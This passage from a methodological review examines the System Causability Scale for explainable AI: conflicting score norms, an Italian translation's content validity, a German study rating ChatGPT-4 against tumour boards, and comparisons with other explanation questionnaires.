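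The last two questions address a gap, because a forensic examiner may have to defend a result in court, and explaining something to someone else is a harder test than feeling that one understands it. The question about repeating the analysis is also useful because it asks about something the examiner has done. But anyone can look up whether an algorithm has been published, so it makes little sense to average people's answers to that question. Siegel and colleagues did not try the questions on any users or say how to score them.

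Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) present *EviGen*, a system that searches years of a patient's health records for evidence that predicts an outcome, such as a later diagnosis of ADHD. It then writes a rationale in which every factor comes with a quotation from the records. Seven clinical reviewers preferred it to the other systems they compared it with. The survey used four SCS items alongside questions about trust and satisfaction, but neither of the two items about causes. Omitting those two may suit a system designed to find predictive evidence, but it means the answers provide little information about causability. The answers also cannot be converted into an SCS score.

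### Comparing one score with another

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a good score. Furby and colleagues state that 0.68 indicates an average response and cite the 2020 paper that introduced the scale, but that figure is the SUS average, not an SCS norm. Alabi and colleagues proposed that a score between 0.5 and 0.7 is moderately low and means the developers should revise the model or the website. Below 0.5, they should probably revise both. Ng and colleagues set the threshold for a good score at 0.8. The dermatology model's 0.68 would therefore be average by the first standard, moderately low by the second and below the threshold by the third.

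Desolda and colleagues were more careful, pointing out that researchers have not used the SCS enough to calculate percentiles and offering their own scores as a baseline for later work. Even that baseline would be difficult to use. The tongue-cancer website scored 0.74, the same as a Blackjack program that gave no explanations, while dermatologists who had concepts, sliders and sometimes saliency maps gave only 0.68. The dermatologists were judging a harder task with a less accurate model, and they knew enough to notice what was missing, so their lower score doesn't mean they would be better off without explanations.

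Differences between versions are more informative when the same people rate all of them, because a generous rater is then generous to every version. Ideally, one version would have no explanation and another would have a false one. Ratings of individual items can also guide a redesign, provided that researchers check them against what the interface allows users to do. Low ratings for control over detail have a different meaning when the interface has no sliders than when it has sliders that people don't use.

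Comparing studies would require the same items, similar raters and a full account of what the raters saw. Research on explainable AI rarely meets these conditions. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a systematic review, found a lack of validation, standardisation and documentation in the field, and recommended developing validated questionnaires.

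## How the scale itself has been tested and judged

Researchers usually check a new questionnaire in several ways before they rely on its scores. First, experts judge whether each item is necessary and relevant (content validity). The designers then collect answers to test reliability. Two people rating the same thing should give similar scores, and so should one person who fills in the form twice, a few weeks apart. If the questionnaire measures a single thing, answers to its items should also rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha summarises this in one number, with 0.7 as a common minimum, and factor analysis shows whether the items split into separate groups. Finally, scores should differ between good and bad examples and relate to other measures as expected (construct validity).

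Holzinger and colleagues reported none of these checks for the SCS. The reliability figures in their paper, alphas of 0.91 and 0.70, are for two groups of items in the SUS and do not apply to the SCS, which has different statements. The evaluation study they announced does not appear to have been published. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, described the validation of the SCS as limited to one small pilot study in medicine, which is probably the Framingham example.

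Before their tongue-cancer study, Alabi and colleagues had three reviewers examine the questionnaire's reliability and validity and reach a consensus. The reviewers' initials match those of three of the paper's authors. Reviewers can reach this kind of consensus because a form looks sensible to them, without learning anything about the scores it will produce.

### The Italian translation

Carmine Attanasio and Alireza Mortezapour of the University of Salerno followed a more formal procedure in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*. Two bilingual translators worked independently, and the researchers reconciled their versions. Another translator, who had not seen the original, put the Italian back into English, and the main developer of the SCS corrected the result. Fifteen experts then judged whether each item was necessary, useful but not necessary, or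 not necessary. Their answers give a content validity ratio:

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

Here *N* is the number of experts and *n* is the number who called the item necessary. The ratio is 1 if all of them did and 0 if half did. If 12 of the 15 experts call an item necessary, the ratio is (12 − 7.5)/7.5 = 0.60. With 11, the ratio is 0.47, just below the study's threshold of 0.49, so an item needed at least 12 votes to stay.

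Item 8, on whether most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, scored only 0.08, so Attanasio and Mortezapour dropped it. They do not discuss why it scored so low, but it is the only item that requires users to guess about other people. The Italian score is the sum of the remaining nine ratings divided by 45, so the same answers can give slightly different scores in Italian and English. For example, the doctor's ratings of the Framingham tool would give 40/45 = 0.89 instead of 0.86.

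Some of the published ratios cannot be right. With 15 experts, the only possible positive values are 0.07, 0.20, 0.33, 0.47, 0.60, 0.73, 0.87 and 1, but the table also contains 0.08, 0.55, 0.59 and 0.88. All but 0.55 are within about 0.01 of a possible value and may be rounding errors. The 0.55 is more serious because it is the ratio for item 5, on understanding causality, and lies between 0.47, which would fail the study's rule for keeping items, and 0.60, which would pass. If only 11 experts rated the item necessary, its ratio would be 0.47, and the rule would have removed the item closest to causability.

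The experts also rated how simple, clear and relevant each item was. The resulting index ranged from 0.38 for item 8 to 0.78 for items 4 and 10. Only those two of the ten items would meet the minimum of 0.78 that Wijekoon and colleagues expect for an index of this kind, although their index covers relevance alone.

Attanasio and Mortezapour then reworded items 1, 3 and 5 to make them clearer. The developer had checked the translation before this step, and the new wording changed the meaning of item 3. Users now rate whether they could adapt the level of detail to requests they had received, as if from somebody else, rather than whether they could change it when they wanted. The meaning of item 6 also changed when "my knowledge base" became "le mie conoscenze di base" ("my basic knowledge"), but the back-translation did not reveal this. A specialist could easily answer the two versions of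 item 6 differently.

In the last step, five students thought aloud as they answered the questionnaire, which led to minor changes. Attanasio and Mortezapour advise caution because they did not test whether scores stay stable over time. They also did not run a factor analysis or compare scores for better and worse explanations. Their results support the content of most of the items but provide no evidence about what a score means.

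### Tumour boards against ChatGPT

The most detailed figures on reliability come from two German hospitals. Rinderknecht, von Winning and colleagues (2024), in *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale Using AI-Based Therapeutic Recommendations*, tested the SCS and a modified version on treatment advice for urological cancers. They wrote 40 realistic but fictitious cases and presented each one to ChatGPT-4 and to a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment. They put the recommendations into the same bulleted format to hide their source.

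At each hospital, two doctors rated the recommendations for 20 cases with the SCS. Two weeks later they rated the same recommendations in a different order, using the modified version. A third doctor settled disagreements. All six doctors are co-authors of the paper, and the two who settled disagreements had also written the cases and proposed the new items.

The doctors appeared to agree closely. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.90 for SCS ratings of the tumour boards' recommendations and 0.74 for ChatGPT's. For the modified version of the scale, the values were 0.95 and 0.81. Values above 0.80 conventionally count as almost perfect agreement.

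Rinderknecht and colleagues treated two ratings as agreeing if they were no more than one point apart. When most ratings are 4 or 5, doctors will usually meet that condition even if they disagree about which recommendations are better. Kappa should correct for this, but the correction seems to have been too small. All 40 kappas for individual items are multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 40 cases if the calculation assumed that doctors agree by chance half the time. If so, the lowest kappa for an SCS item, 0.65, means that the two doctors were more than a point apart on 7 of the 40 cases. The intraclass correlation, a second measure of agreement, adds little. Items with the same kappa always have the same correlation, so both figures probably come from the same simplified data.

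The evidence on internal consistency is also doubtful. The abstract gives alphas above 0.9 for both questionnaires, but the results section has no separate alpha for the SCS. For the modified version, it gives 0.934 for ChatGPT's recommendations and 0.992 for the tumour boards'. The usual formula is:

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

where *k* is the number of items. The tumour boards' scores averaged 0.992 (by coincidence the same number), with a standard deviation of 0.013. On average, then, a recommendation lost only 0.4 of the 50 possible points, and the totals had a variance of about 0.42. If the ratings were whole numbers, the item variances must add up to at least 0.24, so alpha could not have been much above 0.5. The reported 0.992 must come from some other calculation, perhaps on the simplified agreement data, and it does not show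 that the ten items measure one thing.

### What the new items measure

Rinderknecht and colleagues changed every item except item 4 because they found the originals too general for judging a treatment recommendation. Some changes were small, but others replaced the question entirely.

| Item | SCS, in paraphrase | Modified version, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All relevant causal factors included | All relevant facts about the patient included |
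| 3 | Could change the level of detail | All reasonable alternative treatments listed |
| 5 | Helped me to understand causality | Recommendation explained and made transparent |
| 6 | Could use with what I know | Consistent with current guidelines |
| 9 | Did not need more references | Shows access to the latest research and guidelines |

The reason for the changes is sound, since nobody can change the level of detail in a fixed list of bullet points. The new items also have an expert judge whether the content is correct, which addresses a weakness of the SCS. But none of them mentions causes, and most are about the quality of the recommendation. A recommendation could follow the guidelines and list every alternative without helping anyone understand why one treatment is better, so a high score on the modified version is not evidence of causability. The "original" SCS in this study also differed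 slightly from the published one, because its first item referred to the recommendation instead of the data.

Despite these differences, answers to the two questionnaires matched almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93. Rinderknecht and colleagues count this in favour of both versions. But doctors who give similar ratings to a question about adjustable detail and one about alternative treatments may be expressing general approval of the recommendation. Because agreement was defined leniently, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

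The modified version did produce different scores for the two sources, 0.992 for the tumour boards and 0.897 for ChatGPT. The four raters also judged the modified version more suitable for clinical use, giving it an average of 4.4 on a scale where 3 meant no change from the SCS. That is weak support, since they were rating their own team's questionnaire.

The study prepared for a larger trial, CONCORDIA, which was still to come when the paper appeared in November 2024. The plan was to compare tumour boards with ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 110 cases. A model would count as no worse than the boards if its average score was reliably less than 0.15 below theirs. Six of the authors chose that margin through discussion and a secret vote. The margin is generous because every item has equal weight. A recommendation that got the lowest mark for following guidelines and the highest for everything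 else would score 0.92, well within the margin, even though a doctor might consider it dangerous.

### Conflicting verdicts

Reviewers have reached very different conclusions about the scale. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 articles and called the SCS a "structured and validated framework" that was gaining traction. They wanted similar instruments for other aspects of explanations. But they cite the 2020 paper that introduced the scale for the claim that it is validated, and a survey from the same year for its growing popularity. Their literature search ended in February 2024, before either of the studies described above appeared.

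Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* that the SCS, like the "quick and dirty" SUS, puts brevity ahead of validity. This is a fair description of the scale's origins, but it is not a test of the SCS. The SUS has since held up in large studies, but nobody has published comparable data for the SCS.

Rossberg and colleagues validated their own scale more fully than the SCS has been. Their scale measures how well people feel they understand the inputs to a model, such as a credit score or a cholesterol level. They interviewed six experts, held two focus groups, ran a pilot with 89 people and then recruited 1,440 participants. They used half of these participants' answers to find which items grouped together and the other half to check that the same groups appeared. They also borrowed the phrase "most people"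 from item 8 of the SCS, which the Italian experts had rejected, and reworded it to refer to others affected by a decision.

In their review of 73 papers, *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) found nine evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used. The SUS was among them, with two studies, but the SCS was not. This is only weak evidence against the claim that the SCS is becoming a standard, because the review excluded explanations of images, including heatmaps, and studies that tested only one version of a system. These exclusions remove much of the medical research for which Holzinger and colleagues designed the scale, as well as studies like the one on tongue cancer. The search also ended in November 2023.

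The larger problem in the review is that researchers rarely use the same instrument. Only 19 of the 73 papers used one of the nine frameworks. In the other papers, researchers made up their own measures or adapted them from a study that appeared only once in the sample. Even an imperfect common questionnaire therefore has some value, provided that researchers do not treat its popularity as evidence that it is valid.

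### Two other scales

The main alternative is Robert Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which measures how far users feel they understand an AI system well enough. The eight items reproduced in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) include whether an explanation is satisfying, complete, detailed enough and useful for the user's goals. Two of the eight cover whether it shows how accurate and trustworthy the system is, which the SCS leaves out.

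According to Wijekoon and colleagues, Hoffman's team had experts review the items and tested the scale's validity in pilot studies. However, researchers often alter the scale. Kim and colleagues found four studies that used it, and all four had changed it. One study used five items on a seven-point scale, while two others used eight items on a five-point scale. These differences make the results hard to compare, and the original validation may not apply to the altered versions.

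The XEQ scale by Wijekoon and colleagues measures the quality of a whole interaction in which a user may see several explanations. It covers learning, usefulness for the task, whether the explanations meet the user's needs, and engagement. Wijekoon and colleagues started with 40 items, including all ten from the SCS, and edited them down to 32. Thirteen experts rated these for relevance, and 18 were kept. The final scale includes the SCS item on timely and efficient explanations almost word for word, but not those on level of detail and needing support. The items on causes and the one about most people were removed before the experts saw the list.

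Wijekoon and colleagues then tested the 18 items on 238 people, each of whom saw either a good or a deliberately poor version of one of two systems. One system recommended university courses and the other handled welfare applications. The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58. Alpha was 0.96, and factor analysis pointed to one main factor. When 35 participants repeated the questionnaire four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.76. A statistical model trained on the answers identified which version people had seen only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

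| | SCS | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | XEQ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to measure | Causal understanding from an explanation | Feeling of understanding the system well enough | Quality of a whole interaction |
| Number of items | 10 | 8 in a common version | 18 |
| Items that mention causes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert review | 15 experts, for the Italian version | Yes | 13 experts |
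| Tests of the scores | Four doctors, all co-authors | Pilot studies | 238 people, 35 of them retested |

The XEQ scale has much better evidence behind it than the SCS, but it cannot replace the SCS for studying causal understanding, which it does not cover. Because the two scales share items, Wijekoon and colleagues did not compare them. A comparison would still have been useful, since almost identical scores would suggest that the SCS measures general satisfaction.

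### Ratings and performance

All three scales depend on users' beliefs about their own understanding. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, tested how closely such beliefs correspond to performance. They developed six items on whether people feel able to predict what a system will do, then gave them to 200 people who had used a program that classified the sentiment of texts. They varied whether the program explained its outputs and how random its behaviour was, and asked participants to predict what it would do.

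Explanations changed how predictable people found the program but not how often they predicted it correctly. Randomness led people to make more mistakes, but they did not rate the program as any less predictable. In both cases, the ratings alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about what users could do.

The ratings were still somewhat informative, because people who found the program more predictable also tended to predict it better, although greater trust was associated with worse predictions. Schuff and colleagues suggest that earlier ratings may have failed to match performance partly because the questions were too far removed from the ability they were meant to measure. By that reasoning, item 5 of the SCS is more likely than the total score to track causal understanding. Researchers could test this by asking users what would happen if a particular cause changed, and comparing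 their answers with their ratings of item 5.

Effort may also cause ratings to differ from performance. Schuff and colleagues cite a study of university teaching in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. The researchers who ran that study thought students had mistaken the extra effort for a sign of poor learning. Users of an AI system could make the same mistake with an explanation that requires them to think. Explanations score higher on three SCS items for being quick, easy to learn or understandable without help, so one that takes more effort could score lower even if it taught people more.
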